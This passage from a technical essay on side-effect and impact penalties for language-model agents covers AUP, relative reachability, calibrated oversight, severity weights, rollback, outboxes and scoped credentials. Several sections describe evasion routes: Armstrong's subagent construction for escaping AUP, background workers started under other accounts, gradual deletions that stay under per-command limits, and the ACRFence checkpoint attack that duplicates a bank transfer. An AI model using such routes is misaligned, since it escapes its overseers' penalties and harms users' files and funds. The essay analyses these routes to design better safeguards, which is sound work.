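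so it can stay far above the target only if λ keeps growing. But once λ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, and λ falls again. A single step can raise λ by at most $\eta$, so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Substituting that value gives the bound.

The guarantee is weak at first. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 steps, the second term is $11/100$, so the bound allows losses on 16% of steps. The bound comes within one percentage point of the target after 1,100 steps. Starting at $\lambda_0 = 1$ would lower the 100-step figure to 6%, but the agent would take only the baseline action at the beginning, and the designer would need to know $\bar\lambda$.

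That value depends on the overseers. Write $G(s,a)$ for the utility advantage of an action over the baseline. Then $\bar\lambda$ is the largest value, over all states and all candidates other than the baseline, of

$$\frac{G(s,a)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

or zero if no candidate has an advantage. Suppose one command has an advantage of 0.9 and the overseers barely react to it, so that $\Delta = 0.01$. Then $\bar\lambda$ is at least 90, and with the other numbers unchanged the bound for 100 steps is above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

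The proof makes no assumption about how often risky situations occur, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does require that

- the sets of states and actions are finite;
- at least one overseer scores every other candidate differently from the baseline;
- the baseline never causes a loss;
- λ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$;
- the system sees each loss exactly and immediately.

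Overman and Bayati relax the last condition. If losses arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound grows by $D/(t+1)$. If the observed losses contain random errors that average out, the bound gains a term that shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of steps. The term added by a systematic error, such as a judge that always misses one kind of damage, need not shrink. Delay could also be a serious problem on the shared server. If a customer doesn't look for her contract until the agent has run another 50,000 commands, the delay term falls to 0.1 only after 500,000 steps.

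### Tests of CCO

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which the player often has to choose between success and decent behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
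|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, much closer than the bound requires. In the first game, the 15% target did not reduce the reward, and the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. In the second game, even the loosest target reduced the reward by about a fifth. All ten unpenalized runs of that game had the same violation rate and reward, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

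The violation rates also depend on Sonnet 4.5's labels, so they are not an independent measure of ethics. The baseline was the action with the fewest labelled violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The baseline therefore scores 0% by definition. CCO received the same labels as feedback, so the test shows that it can hold a labelled quantity near a target, but not whether the labels were right.

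A gridworld test compares CCO with the original AUP more directly, because its overseers are real Q-functions. An agent crosses a ten-by-twelve board with eight species of animals, which are numerous in summer and sparse in winter, and does harm when it steps on an occupied square. AUP kept λ at 0.2, while CCO adjusted λ to aim for harm on 22.5% of steps. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the harm rate was 22.5% with AUP and 22.9% with CCO, but CCO earned more reward (70 compared with 62). CCO's harm rate also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

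Shorter runs of 70 steps show where the difference comes from. In summer CCO harmed 61 animals and AUP 88, while in winter CCO harmed 55 and AUP 19. CCO moved around more when there were few animals to harm, as intended, but it harmed slightly more animals than AUP over the two runs (116 compared with 107). The comparison also favours CCO because it learned after every step whether it had done harm, while AUP never did.

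In a separate coding experiment, the rate of unwanted outcomes again stayed within about three percentage points of its target. Overman and Bayati also used that setting to compare four baselines: a fixed minimal solution, the candidate with the lowest penalty, the one with the best worst score from any overseer, and the one with the best average score. With a target of 10%, the rates were between 9.8% and 11.1%. This suggests the updates to λ can compensate for different baselines. But for this comparison they do not report how much useful work the agent completed, which a poor baseline could well reduce.

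### How much of AUP remains

CCO's penalty has the same formula as AUP's without the scale factor, but the language-model experiments use an overseer's scores where AUP uses Q-values. A Q-value measures how well the agent could still do at some goal after an action, whereas an overseer's score is a judgment of the action itself. Arbitrary auxiliary goals can work in AUP because the agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together, but there is no similar reason to expect an honesty score to change when a command destroys a backup.

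The absolute value, which AUP uses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown, is harder to justify for such scores. When a higher score means a better action, CCO penalizes an action that an overseer scores above the baseline as much as one it scores equally far below. Suppose a single overseer on the shared server gives 5 out of 10 to ending the turn, 8 to deleting the cache and 2 to deleting the uploads. Both deletions have a penalty of 3. Since deleting the uploads has the higher reward (1 compared with 0.9), no λ makes the agent delete the cache instead. It deletes the uploads when λ is below a third and ends its turn when λ is above that.

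Calibration would not solve this, because raising λ after each bad deletion also pushes the agent away from the good one. The fault probably mattered less in MACHIAVELLI, since the baseline was the least objectionable action available. On the server, the baseline lets the disk fill up, so an overseer would often prefer another action. A designer could penalize only decreases in quality scores and keep the absolute value for scores of the agent's own access or influence. Overman and Bayati did not test this combination.

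Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many settings the true losses arrive rarely, or come from a judge that makes mistakes. A safe baseline can also be hard to specify. For example, if an agent stops midway through the database migration, the shop stays offline and the losses continue, so λ keeps rising and makes the agent more likely to stop. They also say that CCO is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions. An agent that destroys every customer upload once in 100 commands has a loss rate of 1%, well below a 5% target, and λ rises only after the uploads are gone.

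### Weights for severity

Changing λ cannot correct a penalty that ranks two actions wrongly, because it scales both actions' penalties equally. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, a high λ causes the plant to shut down, and a lower one may still let it release toxic waste.

Severity weights can change the ranking. In relative reachability, the state weights $w_s$ that Krakovna and colleagues suggested would replace the plain average:

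$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{s} w_s \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The task bank already supports such weights. If the designer weights sending the contract at 0.6 and the other four tasks at 0.1 each, the penalty for deleting the uploads rises from 0.19 to 0.57 and the penalty for deleting the cache falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Good weights make λ much easier to set, because the agent now deletes the cache for any λ between about 0.2 and 11, instead of only between 3.3 and 5.6.

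The practical difficulty is finding them. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses web traffic. Its system, GuardedAct, simulates a repair and computes

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

for services up to three connections away from the one under repair. Here $w(s)$ is a service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the share of the simulated period during which the service is markedly slower or returns more errors. The data exist in most companies, but traffic is a poor measure of importance for anything that people rarely use. A website with a weight of 0.9 that fails for a tenth of the period adds 0.09. A backup service that handles a handful of requests a day might have a weight of 0.001, so its total loss would add only 0.001.

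GuardedAct then labels each repair as low, medium or high risk, using the 33rd and 66th percentiles of scores from 50 past incidents as cutoffs for its score. About a third of those past scores therefore count as high, even if none of the incidents was serious.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* measures severity differently, with a Blast Radius Score that rates unauthorized effects by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks on each of two agents succeeded 20% of the time, but the agents' scores differed by a factor of 89. That factor depends on how the score weights its four parts, so it doesn't directly measure how much more damage one agent did. The score grades damage already done in a test, and the pilot did not use it as a penalty when agents chose actions.

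Adding up sensible weights can still give poor results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns 0.5 to a tool that reads internal data, 1 to one that reads from an outside service, 2.5 to one that makes reversible changes and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. It warns against summing these weights over all of an agent's tools, because 60 internal read-only tools would get 30 points, more than the 25 points for five tools that can move money. The paper replaces the sum with a bounded formula that treats the breadth of an agent's access separately from its severity.

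### Small steps that add up

A limit on each command lets an agent do a lot of damage in small steps. In the earlier example with 300 contracts, deleting one lowers the success rate of fetching a random contract, initially 0.9, by only 0.003. If the scaffold blocks any command with a penalty above 0.05, it stops the agent from deleting 17 contracts at once but lets it delete all 300 one by one.

Relative reachability also has this problem, because each further loss adds less to its penalty. For independent, irreplaceable files, the $k$-th deletion adds $2^{-k}$. With a limit of 0.01 per command, the scaffold would block any of the first six deletions but allow the seventh and every later one. So if a person has already deleted six files, the agent can delete all the others one at a time.

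Adding the penalties up, as a training reward does, removes the advantage of small steps. With a stepwise baseline, and if nothing else changes, the penalties for the single deletions sum to the total loss:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(s_{t-1}) - V(s_t)\big) = V(s_0) - V(s_T)$$

where $V$ is the success rate of the task. Deleting all the contracts costs $0.9\lambda$ either way. The sum also penalizes temporary changes, however. An agent that moves a folder away and back ten times pays for ten losses, because a penalty on losses gives no credit for restoring anything.

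CCO's updates don't reliably catch gradual damage. If each deletion has a loss of 0.003 and the target is 0.05, every deletion is below the target, so λ falls even as the agent deletes the contracts. Even when each deletion has a loss of 1, the guarantee applies to the average loss per step, so an agent that lists folders 19 times for every contract it deletes averages 0.05 and still meets the target. Counting losses per finished task instead of per command would prevent this dilution.

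*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a cumulative budget. The operators of the system give each resource $r$ a number $\text{blast}(r)$ between 0 and 1, and an agent may use a resource only if

$$\text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{consumed}}$$

where $\beta_{\max}$ is the ceiling and $\beta_{\text{consumed}}$ is the amount already spent. The system updates the total before each action runs. When one agent delegates work to another, the second can never reach more than the first, so an agent can't enlarge its reach by passing the work on.

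The numbers are assigned to resources, not commands, so the formula alone doesn't distinguish reading a contract from deleting it. An agent that runs for months will also use up any fixed budget on ordinary work, so someone has to decide how often to renew it. If the budget allows 20 contract deletions and renews every night, the agent can delete all 300 contracts in 15 days.

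## Effects on people and systems the agent cannot restore

A program can check whether a contract file is missing from a disk and restore it if a copy exists. But many API calls mainly affect people and systems outside the operator's control, for example by changing another company's database or what a customer knows. The scaffold can't snapshot or fork these people and systems, so the penalty has to rely on guesses about them.

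### Disclosure

Suppose the nightly backup job on the shared server starts failing. The agent asks for help with one "create issue" call, which posts the job's log on the backup software's public issue tracker. The log contains the password for the backup store. No files on the server have changed, so a penalty based on snapshots is zero.

Relative reachability would penalize the disclosure if it used the full state $s_t$, which includes what outsiders know, because every state in which no outsider has seen the password is now unreachable. It misses the disclosure when a snapshot replaces $s_t$, because a snapshot records files but not knowledge. AUP misses the disclosure because the agent can still do everything it could do before, so the values $Q_i$ of its auxiliary goals stay the same, at least until somebody uses the password.

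If an agent posts a company's secret to an issue tracker, deleting the post restores the tracker but doesn't make the information secret again. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. How much of the damage the company can repair depends on the secret. It can replace a leaked password in minutes, which makes the old one useless, but it can't replace a customer's medical record.

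A call that only reads can still disclose information. If the agent pastes a contract clause into a web search, the search company receives the clause. A developer would probably mark the search tool as read-only, so a scaffold that doesn't check read-only calls, to reduce false alarms, would not check this one either.

A penalty on the amount of data that leaves the machine can misjudge harm, because a 16-character password can do more damage than 5 GB of public video. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a rule based on the session's history instead. Once an agent has read confidential content, the policy can forbid it to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The rule doesn't require guessing who will read the message. However, it gives a yes or no rather than a graded penalty, and somebody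 has to label the confidential content first.

### Reactions

The script that emails all 2,000 users makes a "send message" call for each of them. Suppose that within an hour 600 people read the email and 200 of them delete files. If the agent then sends a correction, it may explain the error to those 200 people, but it won't restore their files. The earlier state is unreachable, so $R(s_{t+1}; s_t)$ is zero. The correction may still lead to an acceptable state, but that depends on what the readers did in the meantime.

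A fake mail server can count the messages, but it can't show how many readers will delete something they need. A language model could simulate the readers, and the company could check its predictions against the responses to past mailings, but few of those mailings will have asked people to delete files.

Other programs react faster than people. Suppose an agent marks an order as paid by mistake and corrects the entry ten seconds later. By then the shop's software may have sent the warehouse a shipping request, and the warehouse's software may have booked a courier. Snapshots of the order from before the mistake and after the correction would be identical, even though the parcel is on its way.

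### Shared resources

Suppose a company's cloud account allows 50 virtual machines, and 10 are running. Two agents each plan to start 25 more through the provider's "create instance" call. Each agent's preview shows 35 machines in use, which leaves enough for a software release that evening, so each plan has a penalty of zero. If both agents go ahead, the total would be 60 machines. Ten of their requests fail, and the release fails because no machines are left for it.

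The mistake comes from the baseline, because each agent compares its action with a branch in which the other agent does nothing new. The separate penalties, $d(a)$ and $d(b)$, are both zero, but the penalty on both actions together, $d(a,b)$, is positive.

Locks can make even a preview harmful. If an agent previews a deletion inside a database transaction, the database usually locks the affected rows against other changes until the agent cancels the transaction. If the language model takes a minute to evaluate the result, every program that needs to change those rows has to wait, and some will time out. Cancelling restores the rows but does not undo the effects of the failed requests.

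Undoing a step can also damage work that others have built on it. Suppose an agent raises a database's limit from 100 to 200 connections, and a colleague's agent then starts a service that needs 150. Restoring the old limit would break the service. Tallam lists this kind of interleaving as an open problem and adopts a conflict-detection method from databases without working out the details.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to the user. Its system, TaskVM, operates ordinary applications through the screen. If a colleague changes a value while the agent is working on the task, TaskVM marks the conflict and prompts the user to resolve it. That helps when two people edit the same date, but it might not help with the connection limit, because the colleague's agent only relied on the limit and never changed it.

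### Rules that a provider can change

Suppose an agent books $3,000 of hotel rooms through a travel company's "create booking" call. The company also offers a cancel call, which is free to use until the day before the stay, so the booking looks fully reversible. Two weeks later, the company may have changed its terms or withdrawn the cancel call. If so, the transition function has changed, and the agent's original reachability estimate is no longer correct.

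If a cancellation has a 2% chance of failing, the company's expected loss on each booking it tries to cancel is $60. Spreading the risk over many bookings with the same provider doesn't help much, because one change of terms affects all of them.

Waghmare and Sufi propose that each tool declare its inverse, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, what compensation costs and how long recovery remains possible. Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol include none of this. A penalty could use the time limit to give each estimate an expiry date. But the declaration describes the provider's rules when it was written, and the provider may change them without notice.

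The agent's own permission can also lapse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a safeguard for actions that run some time after approval. The safeguard checks the conditions again just before the action and stops it if they have changed. This protects against outdated approvals, but it can't show whether the hotel will accept a cancellation next week.

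### Rollback outside the agent's own system

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that revert the agent's own memory and systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow. Even fewer undo outside effects, such as payments, though the survey doesn't count these separately.

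The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person classified part of the collection, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The collection is also not exhaustive, although Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

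Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat an action that has already affected the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. After the transfer, the agent calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer and tries again. Because the language model generates a different reference number this time, the bank accepts the request as a new transfer. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

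One remedy is to record outside effects in a log that survives the restart. If the agent repeats a logged call, the system returns the recorded result instead of contacting the bank again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that somebody must first identify which effects are irreversible. Any call missing from the log can still happen twice.

### Labels and approval

Several recent designs restrict calls whose effects cannot be compensated for. In Tallam's design, policy writers label each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. Non-compensable actions, such as sending an email, need explicit authorization. The system can check an action just before it crosses the system boundary, the last moment when it can be blocked without needing compensation. Permission for a compensable action also covers the compensation, so the agent doesn't have to wait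 for a second approval while the harm continues. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which decided within microseconds, but not a complete system with a working agent.

TaskVM uses similar labels. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it cannot restore. It restored the earlier state in four of six rollback trials. Two comparison agents, which had no rollback function, restored it in none of eight. In a separate study, 37 people used TaskVM and a chat interface with replayed runs, so the outcomes were the same. They reported more control over recovery with TaskVM. These results suggest that the labels help users, but don't show how often the labels are right.

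To compute the penalty, the agent needs the size of the harm, which a label such as "non-compensable" does not give. That label applies both to a short email to one colleague and to the publication of every customer's contract. If the agent asks for approval, a person has to estimate the harm instead, and that person may know no better than the agent how 2,000 readers will respond.

### The subagent argument

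An agent can evade a penalty even when the designer observes every effect. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a subagent to act for it while its own measured abilities stay the same. Armstrong sets out this argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

His example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent is a robot, and it is rewarded when any robot reaches the blue button. The single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches the red button, so a robot $n$ steps from the red button can attain a discounted value of $\gamma^n$. The agent can also build a second robot from nearby parts and program it. With a stepwise baseline, the agent avoids the penalty as follows.

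1. It assembles the second robot without changing how quickly it could reach the red button itself. Its attainable value matches the baseline, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The pause is long enough that the second robot can't interfere if the agent heads for the red button, so switching it on has no penalty either.
3. From then on, the agent always chooses the no-op. The actual state and the baseline state are identical, and the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

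Inaction rollouts remove some of the second robot's freedom because the agent does nothing in both the simulated future and the real one, so the robot cannot behave well in one and badly in the other. Armstrong argues that the comparison then amounts to a baseline of inaction since the second robot's creation, and that this baseline still fails to limit gains in power.

Suppose the agent starts ten steps from the red button and $\gamma = 0.9$, so its attainable value is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If it walks past the button at a distance of one step, the value rises to 0.9 and the penalty is 0.55. If it sends the second robot along that path instead, the agent is still ten steps away and the penalty is zero. The penalty stays at zero only if the second robot will not press the button, even when ordered to, because otherwise the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting or by giving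 the order. The penalty still prevents the robots from pressing the button, but it no longer prevents them from gaining the power to press it.

Penalties for losses are harder to evade. If the agent gives its only legs to the second robot, and that robot doesn't obey its orders, the agent can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. Armstrong therefore thinks the argument is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, which requires the agent to keep its options but does not limit its power. AUP uses an absolute value, so it does both, but he expects a capable agent to satisfy both constraints with a subagent that it only partly controls.

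The same trick works without a second robot. If the agent disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

### Background processes

Starting a process in a shell is easier than building a robot in a gridworld, because an ampersand at the end of a command is enough to run it in the background. Agents have ordinary reasons to start web servers, test programs, scheduled jobs and other agents. Suppose the agent on the shared server starts a cleanup worker under a new account that can read every upload, and the agent has no access to that account. A program with wide access then keeps running, but AUP assigns almost no penalty because the agent can do no more than before.

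A worker can also respond to its surroundings, so a rollout in a fork may not show what it will do on the real server, even if there is no intent to deceive. Like the email script, a worker that exits when it has no network connection will look harmless in a sealed fork.

Armstrong's example is a theoretical construction, and it assumes an agent that searches for ways around its penalty. But a scaffold that chooses among proposed commands could produce the same result by accident. If one command does the work directly and another starts a worker to do it, the second command will often have the lower measured penalty.

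Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about how serious the problem is. One considered removing $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ from the formula, so that the penalty would depend on the agent's total ability rather than on the change in it. That would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents. This reader concluded that a robust measure has to include details of the environment, much as society uses complicated rules to decide when parents are responsible for what their child breaks. Another reader replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and called responsibility "a red herring". The SafeLife experiments support the claim about simple measures, but they did not test for subagents.

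Another objection was that the second robot's program might be circular, because it has to recognize the agent's best route to the red button, and that route depends on what the second robot does. Armstrong answered that a simple rule is enough, such as getting out of the way when the agent starts moving.

Armstrong doubts that a designer could identify subagents in the gridworld in advance, since even a rolling boulder could serve as one. Identifying them is easier in software, because an operating system records which process started which. A container can hold all of the agent's processes, and the scaffold can treat everything inside it as part of the agent. Identification becomes hard again when the agent adds a job to the system's scheduler, starts a program at a cloud provider or asks a colleague's agent for help.

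To close this gap, the scaffold has to add the child agent's penalties to the parent's. Limiting permissions is not enough. In Tallam's design, a child never has more authority than its parent, but it could still take permitted actions for which the parent would be penalized. Measuring the owner's options also helps, because the agent can't keep those constant by restricting itself. If the child deletes contracts, the owner's tasks fail, but a task bank that counts only losses would still miss the child's access to private data.

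### Requirements for use outside test environments

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri set three requirements for a method to work in the real world. It should offer guarantees before the agent first acts there, cope with partial observation and chaotic systems, and still allow some high-impact actions. They argue, without experiments, that none of relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method meets all three. The table applies these requirements to the substitutes available for a language-model agent.

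| Requirement | Where the substitutes help | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees before the first real action | A sandbox shows a command's file changes before they take effect | Calls to outside services; undo estimates that the agent has to learn from experience |
| Partial observation and chaos | Several no-action branches show how much the recorded features vary by themselves | What people know and how they will react |
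| Allowing some high-impact actions | Severity weights and human approval can let a database migration go ahead | The penalty itself does not separate good large changes from bad ones |

The sandbox comes closest to meeting a requirement, but only for effects that stay inside it. Calibrated Collective Oversight has a proven bound, but the bound limits average losses over many steps and gives little protection on the first step. No substitute meets the second requirement once people are involved.

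The third requirement is more open to dispute. Schimpf and Fluri are thinking of an extreme case where a well-intentioned AI must take drastic action to stop a dangerous one. A commenter suggested that a safe system should instead report the side effect and let a person decide whether to include it in the task. The reply was that people may not understand a very capable system's plan. The suggestion is more practical for ordinary server work, because an engineer can usually judge whether a migration is worthwhile.

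Schimpf and Fluri also show how another agent can disable the future-task method. Its bonus depends on what an imaginary reference agent could still do after inaction. If a hostile agent would destroy nearly everything after inaction, the reference agent can complete no tasks and the bonus is zero whatever the real agent does. The task bank has the same fault, and a half-finished migration hides other damage for the same reason. If malicious software will encrypt the whole server tonight unless the agent removes it, the agent could remove it, delete all the uploads itself and incur no penalty for any task due tomorrow.

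### Narrowing the environment

Since nobody can measure every outside effect, a designer can restrict the agent to effects that a program can measure. For example, the agent can work on a staging system, a separate copy for testing changes before they reach customers. As with captured file writes, the scaffold computes the penalty before applying the changes to the live system.

Delayed sending does something similar for messages and payments. The agent puts them in an outbox that holds them for, say, 30 minutes, and deleting them before they are sent restores the earlier state exactly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that rejects outdated requests and sends the others through an outbox that ignores repeats. That outbox would have stopped the second transfer to Bob, provided it recognized the two requests as the same payment despite their different reference numbers.

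The scaffold has to compute the penalty for the message's release, not just for placing it in the outbox. Otherwise a stepwise baseline would miss the release, as it misses a scheduled deletion when there are no rollouts.

Scoped credentials limit what a call can affect. In Tallam's design, each agent in a chain of delegation has a set of permissions, and the last agent can use only

$$K_{\text{eff}} = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_n$$

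leaving out any that have expired. Here $K_0$ contains the permissions of the person who gave the original instruction, and the later sets belong to the agents that passed the work on. If the engineer can delete any file and send email, but the agent's credential covers only the build cache, the agent can delete only the cache.

This makes the penalty on the shared server much easier to compute. With that credential and no network access, the agent can at most delete the whole cache, which the machine can regenerate in two hours. The penalty no longer has to account for contracts, backup times or the reactions of 2,000 users. It is needed only for choosing which cache files to delete, for example to spare those that a release needs at five o'clock.

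The credential now provides most of the protection by ruling out other work. This suits a request for disk space, because the cache is large enough to meet it. But an agent that answers customers' complaints has to send messages to people, and an outbox only delays when they read them.
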